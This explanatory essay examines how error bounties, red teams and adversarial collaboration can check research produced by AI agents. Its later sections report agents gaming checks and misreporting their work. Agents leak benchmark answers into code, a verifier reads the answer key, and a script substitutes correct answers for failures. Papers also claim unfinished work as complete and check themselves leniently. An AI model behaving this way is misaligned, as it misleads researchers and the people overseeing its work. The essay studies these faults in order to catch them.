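# Error bounties, red teams and adversarial collaboration as checks on research done by AI agents

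## Three ways of organising criticism of research

Error bounties, red teams and adversarial collaborations each give somebody the explicit job of finding what is wrong with a study. An error bounty is a payment for each confirmed error, usually larger for more serious ones. A red team is a group that attacks a study to expose its faults before release. An adversarial collaboration is a joint study by researchers who disagree and who settle in advance which test would decide between their views. Scientists have tried all three on one another's work. In 2026, however, AI agents also produce a large amount of research, and the cheapest critic available is often another AI agent. The people who designed these methods had in mind human critics, who have careers, reputations and limited time.

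### What research agents produce

A research agent is a language model that carries out a study with software tools and writes it up. The model repeatedly reads what has happened so far, picks an action, such as searching for a dataset or running a regression, and gets the result. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) notes that such systems are also called "AI scientists" and "co-scientists".

The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *AI-Generated Economics Papers*, describes a system he built in August 2026. A person enters a topic, often a single line, and no one intervenes after that. Claude, a model from Anthropic, finds a question, reads the literature, gathers data, runs the analysis, writes the paper and submits it to simulated referees. One 65-page paper uses the arrival of data centres in 182 American counties to test whether they raise electricity prices. Furman presents the papers as unverified experiments.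 Agents have also done laboratory work. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), people assembled the apparatus and set safety limits. Agents then chose the research question, wrote the control software, took the measurements and gave the manuscript to separate reviewer agents.

AI agents produce a lot of research for the money. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of commercially available agents a scope, such as a branch of optimisation theory, but no scientific ideas. Within a few weeks, the agents produced material for 45 potential papers, including 22 complete drafts, on subscriptions costing 800 dollars a month. The same usage would have cost more than 15,000 dollars at metered prices. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, report on a project that generated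 1,000 economics papers between January and April 2026.

arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before any journal has reviewed them, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) names AI tools as one cause of the increase. arXiv then tightened its limit on how many papers one person may submit. It still received about 42,000 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). These counts include work that people did with and without AI, so they are a better measure of the workload for those who must check papers than of how much AI agents write.

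An AI checker found errors in all 1,000 of the agents' economics papers and at least one severe error in 842 of them, according to an article in The Economist quoted in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026). The Economist also had Refine, a firm that checks research with AI, examine 100 papers that the five leading economics journals had accepted in 2026. One in ten contained a grave error. The Economist warns against comparing the two results directly, because the checkers differed, a human reviewer looked over Refine's papers for serious errors, and "severe" need not mean the same as "grave". Still, an unchecked agent paper is likely to contain a serious error.

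### Why peer review lets errors through

In ordinary peer review, a journal's editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, who advise on whether to publish it. Journals rarely pay them. In a poll by the firm SciPinion, reported in *scipoll insights the current state of scientific peer review activity*, 41% of reviewers spent two to four hours on a typical review and another 31% spent four to eight. Editors mainly ask for a verdict on the paper as a whole. A few hours are enough to judge whether the question matters and the conclusions look plausible, but seldom enough to rerun an analysis. Reviewers also don't always have the data. *Journal policies and editors' opinions on peer review* found that most of the editors in its survey support reviewers who request access to data, which suggests that reviewers often have to ask for it.

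Reviewers may not read even what a paper does include. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) describes a 2019 theory paper evaluated by ten reviewers and advisers, none of whom seemed to have read the proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise several controlled trials in which experimenters inserted errors or weaknesses into a manuscript. Reviewers found between a quarter and a third of them, and training helped little. Elson, Hussey and colleagues conclude in *ERЯOR* that peer review was not designed to catch errors, that most errors are found by chance, and that science rarely rewards anyone for looking for them. This conclusion led them to set up a bounty programme.

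Dedicated searches find many problems that referees let through. Ben Golub, who has a stake in the error-finding tool Refine as one of its creators, says it finds problems in at least a third of papers that have already been refereed, according to Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026). Matthew Schwartz, Isaiah Andrews and Jesse Shapiro had a language model rerun the published code and data behind economics articles. Across 4,452 of these packages, the model flagged discrepancies with the printed findings in 3,460 articles or their appendices, according to a summary quoted in Cowen's *Merging LLMs and economics research* (2026). Because a discrepancy can be trivial, 3,460 is the number of articles with something to check, not the number with false results.

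### Bounties, red teams and rivals

Each scheme has a producer, the person or agent whose research is under scrutiny, and a checker, the person or agent that looks for errors in it. Each also needs adjudication, which means deciding whether a reported error is real and how serious it is. An arbiter is a neutral party who does this or settles disputes between the sides.

The error bounty comes from the software industry, where companies pay outsiders who report flaws in their programs, and pay more for more dangerous flaws. Netscape ran an early "bug bounty" for its web browser in 1995. Elson and colleagues adapted the model for highly cited scientific papers, adding a payment to the authors if their work proves reliable.

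Red teams began as a military exercise in which a red team attacks something and a blue team defends it. *Red Teams*, LaPlume's glossary entry on open science, describes the scientific version as a set of designated critics with a financial incentive to find errors in a project's materials, code or writing. It traces this version to the Red Team Challenge of 2020.

Adversarial collaboration comes from psychology. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed that scholars who disagree should design a fair test together and publish the result whichever side it supports. The Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania, which supports such studies, expects each participant to act as a check on the other.

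The table gives the usual form of each scheme. Individual programmes depart from it.

| | Error bounty | Red team | Adversarial collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the critic | The programme that pays, or critics volunteer | The producer, or the institution behind the producer | The opposing sides agree to work together |
| When the critic enters | Usually after publication | Once there is a plan or draft, before release | Before anyone collects the data |
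| What the critic earns | Money for each confirmed error, by severity | A fee, a reward for each error, or both | Shared authorship and a fair test of the critic's own view |
| Who adjudicates | An arbiter whom the programme appoints | The producer, or an arbiter where money depends on the answer | Both sides, through the test they agreed on, with an arbiter for disputes |
| Errors it suits | Wrong numbers, coding mistakes, citations that do not support the claim | The same, plus weak designs and overstated conclusions while repair is still possible | Tests that favour one side, and interpretations that only one side would accept |

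A bounty hunter earns nothing for a complaint that the arbiter rejects, so the hunter has reason to look for errors that anyone can verify from the published material and to avoid vaguer complaints, such as that a study asked the wrong question. A red team can raise such complaints early enough for the producer to change course, but the producer often chooses the team and can pick friendly critics or ignore unwelcome criticism. Rivals in an adversarial collaboration have the strongest motive to object to a biased test. However, they have much less reason to look for an arithmetic error that helps neither theory, and an assumption that both sides share may go unchallenged.

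A laboratory could combine the three schemes by having two rivals design a study, asking a red team to attack the draft, and keeping a bounty open after publication. An adversarial collaboration takes more resources than a bounty, because it requires a new study to settle one dispute, whereas a bounty can cover work that already exists.

### Recall, precision and severity

Suppose 100 papers contain 20 errors in total. A checker reads them all and files 30 reports, each about a different suspected error, and an arbiter confirms 15 of them.

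- Recall is the share of the errors present that the checker found: 15 / 20 = 75%.
- Precision is the share of the checker's reports that were real errors: 15 / 30 = 50%.

The checker therefore missed five errors and raised 15 false alarms. A checker that reports every doubtful sentence will usually gain recall and lose precision, and lower precision means more work for the arbiter per confirmed error. If the arbiter needs two hours for each report, the 30 reports take 60 hours, or four hours for each confirmed error. Had the checker filed 300 reports to find the same 15 errors, recall would still be 75%, but precision would drop to 5% and each confirmed error would take 40 hours of the arbiter's time.

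In practice, nobody knows how many errors a paper contains. An arbiter who works through all the reports can calculate precision but not recall, because the reports don't include the errors that the checker missed. Testers get round this by planting a known number of errors in a paper. Both measures also depend on the arbiter's judgement. For example, an arbiter who confirms false alarms makes a checker look more precise than it is.

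Severity is how far an error changes what a study may conclude, from a typing slip to a false main result. Overall recall does not measure it. If 16 of the 20 errors were slips and four were false main results, a checker could reach 75% recall by finding 15 slips and none of the false results. *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* (Cowen, 2026) describes an audit of economics papers that graded errors by severity. A major error materially changes a core number, a moderate one affects secondary results or shifts a core result modestly, and a minor one is a slip of presentation or arithmetic. Two AI models audited each paper separately, and a third agent tried to refute every reported problem, then graded those it could not refute. The scale is useful elsewhere, whether or not one accepts the audit's verdict.

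The direction of an error matters as well as its size, because an agent that optimises for a reviewer's score has a reason to keep errors that improve its results. *PaperAnchor* (2026) planted up to six errors in each of 24 papers. Of a full set of six, four improved a result of the paper's own method by 6 to 13%, and two were neutral changes to a last digit.

### When producer and checker are both agents

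Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott estimate that the lowest price of a checker with 50% recall fell roughly ninetyfold in the year before their September 2026 report. A bounty that once had to persuade a specialist to do days of work can now attract someone who runs an agent on thousands of papers and submits whatever it flags. Adjudicating those submissions is still expensive, at least as long as a person does it.

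Speed also matters, because agents can produce research faster than people can check it. Gusev and Bernal Neira allowed three working days to check each of their 45 potential papers and eight proposed experimental programmes. That comes to about 160 working days, or more than seven months for one person, for output that had taken a few weeks. They think this estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. Agents can check work fast enough to keep up. In the same project, a new agent with no memory of the work had to review each result, and agents found and corrected every error that the two researchers know of before a person had looked. This is weak evidence about how many errors remain, since the human review is far from finished. But using agents means that red-teaming can happen many times a day instead of once before release.

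Agents can also leave more for a checker to examine. A run record is the code, data, outputs and logs that show what a research agent did, and *Symposium* (2026) proposes a framework for keeping such a record separate from the agents that add to it. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that an assessment of 135 AI-generated papers found integrity defects in 114 and showed the limits of checking only the final manuscript.

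Agents also lack the personal stakes of human critics. A human reviewer who accepts flawed work can lose reputation, and a human rival may have spent years on the theory under test. An agent has no career, so it loses nothing by passing a bad paper or by criticising a powerful professor's, and any bounty goes to whoever operates it. Some designers build substitute incentives. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, describes MoltJournal, a preprint server on which agents earn the right to publish only by writing reviews that an editor judges adequate. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue instead that people can test an agent's record directly, and that a measured record is a better basis for trust than a reputation that hardly anyone checks.

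Common training is harder to eliminate by design. Language models learn from much the same text, so a producer and checker built on similar models may both tend to miss the same kinds of error. Torres reports the experience of Yue Shen, whose team gave separate agents the roles of coordinator, executor and reviewer in a protein design competition. The reviewer helped but did not guarantee correct work, because the agents shared assumptions. Adding more reviewers of the same sort helps less than it appears to. In one measurement that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, nine model judges made the same mistakes so often that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes. In their own runs, Gusev and Bernal Neira had one company's model check work from another's, which they say reduces the overlap in mistakes but does not remove it.

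## Whether finding an error is easier than doing the research

Error bounties, red teams and adversarial collaborations only make sense if checking a study takes less work than producing it. Otherwise, a laboratory might as well run the study twice. The amount of work depends on what the checker has to establish. Confirming an error that someone has already pointed out is usually quick. Finding a new error takes longer, and showing that no errors remain takes longest.

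### Why checking is often cheap

One counterexample disproves a general claim. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it, but four numbers that broke the rule would have disproved it, and anyone could have checked them by arithmetic. Similarly, one false step invalidates a proof as written.

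Some checks on empirical research are also much quicker than the work itself. A checker may need only minutes to rerun a script that took weeks to write, or to compare a number in a table with the file the script produced. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives an extreme example. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed answer takes a split second.

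AI has made the search faster too. On 20 November 2026 the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proposed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alessandro Masullo had written the draft without AI, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models, according to Torres (2026), in *No. 035*. Someone still has to confirm those reports, but each one points to a particular place in the 940 pages.

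### What a search for errors leaves open

Suppose a proof has 400 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and a checker who would recognise the mistake on sight reads the steps in random order. This unguided search takes about 200 steps on average, half the work of certifying a correct proof of the same length, which requires reading all 400. Once the checker has found the error, everyone else needs to look at only that step, which saves much more work. Real checkers also miss errors, so even a complete reading does not show that the proof is sound.

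Omissions are harder to find, because nothing on the page shows them. If a treatment has no effect and a researcher tests it on 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one result looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the paper reports only one significant result, every number in it can be correct and every script can run. To find the fault, a checker needs a record of the other 19 tests, or enough experience to suspect that they exist.

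Judging a study's design may take as much expertise as doing the study. The agent-written paper on data centres and electricity prices compares counties over time. To judge it, a checker must know how American utilities set prices, why companies build data centres in one county rather than another, and what else changed in those counties. Somebody who knows all that could probably have designed the study.

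### Wentworth's argument and the replies

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), argues that checking a solution is not, in general, easier than producing one. He says people believe otherwise because they think about a class of problems called NP. These are, roughly, the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, so checking them is easy by definition.

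Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. It is trivial to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it halts. He sees everyday versions of this. He argues that writing secure software is easier than verifying that somebody else's software is secure, and that people find reviewing a paper easier than writing one only because nobody expects a reviewer to catch every problem.

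Critics reply that the halting example compares unequal tasks, since the writer needs one program and the verifier must handle all of them. A customer can accept only programs that obviously halt or come with a proof that they do. Similarly, anyone can multiply two large primes and claim that the result has exactly two prime factors, but a checker can confirm this quickly only if given the factors. When both tasks concern the same object, checking can be easier than finding. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, gives a precise sense in which finding true statements about a program is harder than checking statements that someone supplies.

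The critics also argue that a flaw is usually easy to recognise once somebody has explained it. One of them had looked at entries to a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that lay readers could soon see the trick when told where it was. An AI checker could therefore find flaws that people would miss, and people could then confirm them. Wentworth answers that flaws nobody can recognise would go unnoticed, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare. He adds that juries are notoriously unreliable even though lawyers on each side point out the other's mistakes. His critics would settle the matter by experiment, looking for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to recognise, in fields where the truth eventually becomes known. Computer security is one such field, because someone can test a suspected hole by trying to break in through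 it.

For an error bounty, the critics have the stronger argument, because the hunter has to say exactly what is wrong and the arbiter only has to confirm that claim. Wentworth's point applies when people take a lack of reports as a sign that a study is sound. If every problem a checker reports is fixed until the reports stop, that shows only that this checker can find no more problems. A customer also cannot always send back work because it is hard to verify. A laboratory can demand code and data from a research agent, but a comparison of counties will still be harder to verify than a randomised experiment, however well it is documented.

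### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Research is easiest to check when it is a formal proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the communities around Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

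The certification followed four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out nine days earlier in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026).

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem? Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. Does the code prove that statement and no other? Two independent tools compared the theorem proved with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
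4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a fault in Lean? Lean's own kernel, the small program that checks each step, accepted it. So did several independently written checkers. Two of these come with proofs, relative to standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks and reports, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separately written kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend. No referee could have read that much in a day. The software checked every step, so the result covers errors that nobody thought to look for.

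Checking a proof can still take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A proof checker cannot answer Buzzard's first question. He gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would spot this error in two lines of code, and no proof of the false statement could compile. But a true statement that is weaker than the paper's theorem can have a valid proof. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity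 conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper.

The Riemann hypothesis was easy in this respect, because experts had agreed on a formal statement long before anyone had a proof. For other theorems, writing the formal statement alone can take a lot of work. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. A system from the company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, whose formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups.

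The mathematician Terence Tao helps run Palomar, a registry of Lean proofs that opened in August 2026. A mechanical tool checks that each submission proves its formal statement, and a language model then judges whether that statement matches the description in words (Tao, 2026, *Palomar*). The second check brings back the risk that a model that wrote the statement and the model judging it will misunderstand it in the same way.

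A valid Lean proof may differ from the written proof that accompanies it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The machine check therefore supports the formal theorem but does not show that the written argument is free of errors. The paper also proves that faithful translation from ordinary language into Lean is, in a technical sense, harder than the halting problem. This limits what a method can guarantee in every case, but does not establish how often translations go wrong in practice.

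Certifying the Riemann proof did not enable people to understand it. Alpöge published no readable paper, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version would run to 60,000 pages. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic cut the Lean code to about 76,000 lines with Claude's help, and the shorter version also passed Rubinstein's checks. Rubinstein has used several AI models to draft a 265-page guide to the argument. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but does not prove any of them outright. Torres reports that other mathematicians have proposed a public collaboration to extract a proof that people can read.

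In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but considers this basically an appeal to authority because he has not studied the arguments himself. Cohn argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that the main purpose of academic mathematics is understanding, and that people who lack it cannot work out which questions to ask. Someone who only wants to rely on the Riemann hypothesis can do so now, but no proof checker does the work of finding out why it is true or what else the method can prove.

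### When agents outpace the people checking them

Few studies come with a formal proof, and without one, human review becomes the bottleneck. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a few weeks of their agents' work created more than seven months of reviewing. Within the first day of one run, the agents wrote more notes than the two researchers could read in a week. The drafts alone run to about 1,700 pages.

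For a person, reviewing a paper still takes much less work than producing one. The estimate allows three working days to review each paper, while Gusev and Bernal Neira say that a typical researcher in these fields publishes a few papers a year. The backlog arose because agents have reduced the work of producing a paper so much that reviewing it now takes more.

Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, although they expect some drafts not to survive review. Some results have Lean proofs, but the two had not yet confirmed that the formal statements match the drafts. The program that does the checking can also be faulty. The agents built a program to certify lower bounds for 289 optimisation problems, and first reported success on 269. Another agent later audited the work and found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected.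 When the agents repaired it and rechecked the old records, 188 bounds passed. A new run certified 203. Nobody showed that any of the original bounds was false, but many of them were no longer justified.

Gusev and Bernal Neira distinguish between checks by machine, judgement by agents and judgement by people, and propose that each field decide which of these a given kind of result needs. To test whether agents review well enough, experts would examine a random sample of the claims that agents had accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the exercise whenever the models changed. This would take far less work than reading everything. However, a sample can only estimate how often agents accept bad work, and it cannot show whether a particular paper outside the sample is sound.

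### Measured gaps between generating and verifying

Experimenters can measure how well a model checks solutions by giving it a problem and a proposed solution, without the reference answer, and asking whether the solution is correct. One team did this with 14 open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o on 12 sets of problems in mathematics, factual knowledge and reasoning. The verifiers recognised correct answers more reliably when the problems were easy. Mistakes made by weak models were also easier to detect than those made by strong models.

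The second finding matters for research agents because it suggests that a better producer makes errors that are harder to find. Suppose a weak producer is right 60 times in 100, and a checker accepts 90% of its correct answers and rejects 80% of its wrong ones. The checker accepts 54 correct answers and eight wrong ones, so the error rate falls from 40% to 13%. Now suppose a stronger producer is right 90 times in 100, and the checker still accepts 90% of the correct answers but rejects only 40% of the wrong ones. It accepts 81 correct answers and six wrong ones, so the error rate falls from 10% to 7%. The accepted work is better than the weak producer's, but the checker has improved it much less.

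These figures are invented, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the experiment is poor evidence about how well current models verify. It also used problems with known answers, which few research questions have.

For 2026, individual projects allow comparisons of the time spent on research and on checking, though time is a different measure from ability. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite figures showing that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to produce the Navier–Stokes proof and a further 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it. Human review of the 166-page report was still incomplete weeks later. Gusev and Bernal Neira also cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists, in which 46% of those who save time by using AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. On that evidence, checking uses up some of the time that AI saves, but usually not all of it.

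### Kinds of claim by cost of checking

The table lists the checks roughly from least to most effort, but some cases depart from this order. For example, a formal statement with thousands of lines of definitions can take longer to judge than a simple statistical choice.

| Kind of claim | What the checker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Runs proof checkers and reads the formal statement | The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
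| Number against output | Compares the printed figure with the file that the code wrote | A table has 0.42 where the output has 0.042 |
| Code against description | Reads both and looks for differences | The code treats a number as a standard deviation and the text means a variance |
| Statistical choice | Reruns the analysis another way and judges which way suits the data | An analysis counts repeated readings from one county as independent |
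| Causal design | Looks for other explanations and for data that could rule them out | Electricity prices were already rising where companies built data centres |
| Interpretation | Judges whether the result supports the wider conclusion | A paper applies a result from 182 counties to the whole country |
| Importance | Compares the result with other work and waits to see who uses it | A sharper mathematical bound may or may not change what anyone does |

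When checking formal proofs or comparing reported numbers with code output, a checker can cover every item, so finding no errors is strong evidence that none of that kind remain. It isn't evidence about other kinds of error, because a reported number can match the output of faulty code.

Comparing code with its description takes more skill, but the reviewer can see both. Torres reports an example from Carlisle Rainey of Florida State University. A researcher wrote N(0, 2) for a normal distribution with a variance of 2, but the statistical software Stan treats the second number as the standard deviation, so the variance was 4, twice what the researcher intended. Rainey thinks agents would catch such slips, which human reviewers routinely miss.

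Rerunning an analysis with different statistical choices takes little work, but deciding which version is right may take a lot. Suppose a study of electricity prices has 120 monthly readings from each county. If whatever makes a county unusual stays the same from month to month, the 120 readings carry little more information than one. An analysis that treats them as independent could then report a margin of error about eleven times too small, since √120 is roughly 11. An agent can show within minutes that the result depends on this choice, but somebody still needs to know enough about electricity prices to judge how similar one month is to the next.

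For causal designs and interpretations, a checker can often raise a good objection in much less time than the study took. Settling the objection may need new data, in which case the check is itself research and takes as much work. A lack of objections is little evidence that the study is sound unless the checker knows the subject well enough to have thought of them.

No one can check a judgement of a result's importance against a known answer on the day of publication. Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest comparing such judgements with later outcomes, such as whether anyone used or replicated the result, but those outcomes can take years to appear.

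## Giving the checker the code, data and logs

A checker can compare a reported number with the file it came from only if the producer hands over the file, so anyone who sets up a check must first decide how much of the producer's work the checker may see. Research agents can hand over far more than most human researchers keep, but many schemes still give the checker only the finished paper.

### Four levels of access

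Each level in the table includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the checker sees | What the checker can do | Faults that first become visible |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Redo the arithmetic, follow the reasoning, look up citations | Contradictions, impossible statistics, wrong formulas, conclusions that go beyond the reported results |
| Text with code | Compare the described method with the program | A method that differs from its description, test answers leaking into the program, results typed in by hand |
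| Code with data | Rerun the analysis, and run it in other ways | Figures that do not come out again, results that depend on one doubtful choice |
| Full run record | Trace each number to a run and count all the runs | Numbers from the wrong run, unreported failures, claims of work that nobody did |

A checker can find serious faults from the text alone. If 20 people answer a question on a whole-number scale, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. The program statcheck recalculates p-values, a common measure of statistical significance, from the other statistics printed beside them. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that used statcheck on roughly 250,000 p-values from psychology and found at least one inconsistency in about half the papers. Such tests show only whether a paper's figures are consistent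 with each other, so a consistent set of figures from the wrong experiment would pass.

Adding the code helps even if the checker never runs the full experiments. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* describes AuditOwl, a system in which an agent compares a paper's claims with its code and a second pass tries to refute each finding. It was run on 100 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. AuditOwl could retrieve code for 87 of them, and it reported 609 discrepancies in those 87, 388 of medium or high severity. Most were missing code or differences between the described method and the program. Eleven researchers examined 120 findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial. This is high precision, but it doesn't tell us how many discrepancies AuditOwl missed. Only 8% of the papers had code that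 AuditOwl could find for every result it traced.

ReproRepo, by Li, Wei and colleagues, instead tests agents against problems that people reported while trying to use the code of 1,149 machine-learning papers. Agents identified many of the same problems without running the code.

### Text-only referees in a society of agents

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint that the company alphaXiv released on 19 November 2026, compares several levels of access within one large experiment. Maier (2026) describes it in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace, and produced 936 studies. The project grew from one laboratory to five, then 35. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not to write code, debug it or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

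The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. Most of their experiments used open language models with at most 14 billion parameters, which are small enough for others to rerun the experiments. Agents audited headline findings by recomputing them from the saved outputs, and reproduced every claim they tested. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected something they had claimed before their papers came out.

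In the final week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, with an agent as editor and agents as referees. The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. Its referees read only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Only 11 of the 21 objections therefore pointed to a broken draft, barely better than chance.

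The referees failed on the corrected versions because they objected to the limitation that these versions openly disclosed. The journal's editor concluded that referees who see no code "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". An agent that wants to pass such a review therefore has an incentive to leave a weakness out rather than admit it.

Sixteen pairs of papers are a small sample, and stronger referees might do better. However, all 21 configurations of text-only judges in the study also failed a simple sanity check with scrambled words.

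These results also weaken the finding, reported in Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026), that the agents produced more rigorous research than humans. Two Gemini models read 202 agent papers and matching human preprints, without the code, and scored the agents about two points higher out of ten on rigour. According to Maier, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured replication procedure. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

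### Turning criticisms into scripts

A guest editor at the journal wrote a script to test each of 276 criticisms from referees and ran the scripts on the deposited data.

| Referee's label | Criticisms tested | Overturned the headline result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 | 49% |
| Minor | 120 | 24 | 20% |

The referees' labels were somewhat informative, since a major criticism was more than twice as likely as a minor one to overturn the headline result. But half of the major criticisms left that result standing, and 24 of the 101 criticisms that overturned it were labelled minor. These shares don't measure how often the referees were right, because a criticism can be correct without overturning the headline result.

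Scripts also make adjudication easier. The arbiter needs to judge whether a script tests the criticism fairly, and can then look at the result. Without the data, the arbiter has to weigh the referee's argument against the producer's reply.

In another case, reading the code was enough to find problems. When the journal ran out of credit to pay its referees, the agent editor read the code for three submissions in the queue. Within 15 minutes, it found a mismatch between the code and the claims in each.

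- In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- In another, the prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- In the last, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent audited its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy dropped from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. Three papers are too few to show how common such faults are, but each fault undermined a central claim, and the editor needed only minutes to find it.

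### Into the Unknown

The Society's agents deposited their files with each study. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well such files support what agents write. They asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US Department of Energy national laboratories, to choose papers of their own and propose follow-up studies that nobody had published. The scientists proposed 15 problems, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and set conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 submissions.

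Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and ample computing power, with no time limit. If an agent stopped early, the experimenters restarted it up to five times. Each agent had to submit a paper, code and logs, and the experimenters told it in advance that every number in its paper must trace to a log. A language model, GPT-6-Astra, then graded each submission four times against a list of specific questions.

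The grading separates integrity from scientific quality. A paper with a disappointing result passes the integrity check if it describes the work honestly, and an impressive paper fails if its numbers contradict the logs. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed. The commonest reasons overlap, because one paper can have several faults:

- the paper did not match its code or the planned procedure (90 submissions);
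- reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence (85);
- the paper described work as complete that the agent had not done (68).

Only two of the 135 submissions presented results as computed by the program when the agent had typed them into the code. None met all the scientists' conditions.

A paper fails the check if it fails a single question, so the 114 papers that failed include some with only one fault. But every submission from six of the nine agents still failed under a looser standard that requires a paper to satisfy only 90% of the questions. Newer models did better. GPT-6-Astra passed the strict check on 11 of its 15 papers, compared with six for the older GPT-5.6-Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed on four, compared with none for Claude Opus 5. The overall failure rate is therefore likely to soon be out of date.

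The result also depends on the judge, and the original judge was the same model as the best-performing producer. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions using the same questions. Like the original judge, it rated the OpenAI agents cleanest, but it passed 12 of the 30 submissions, while the original judge had passed six.

Lee and colleagues then read the logs of 64 runs by hand to see how agents had missed their own faults. In 58 of the runs, the agent had checked its work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launching script scheduled them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to confirm that all its runs were complete, but took the list of runs from the launching script instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs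 had never started. In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but wrote up the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it.

Checking was quick when the checker had the files. The agents took 1,943 hours to produce the 135 submissions, and the grading took 63 hours, about 3% as long.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

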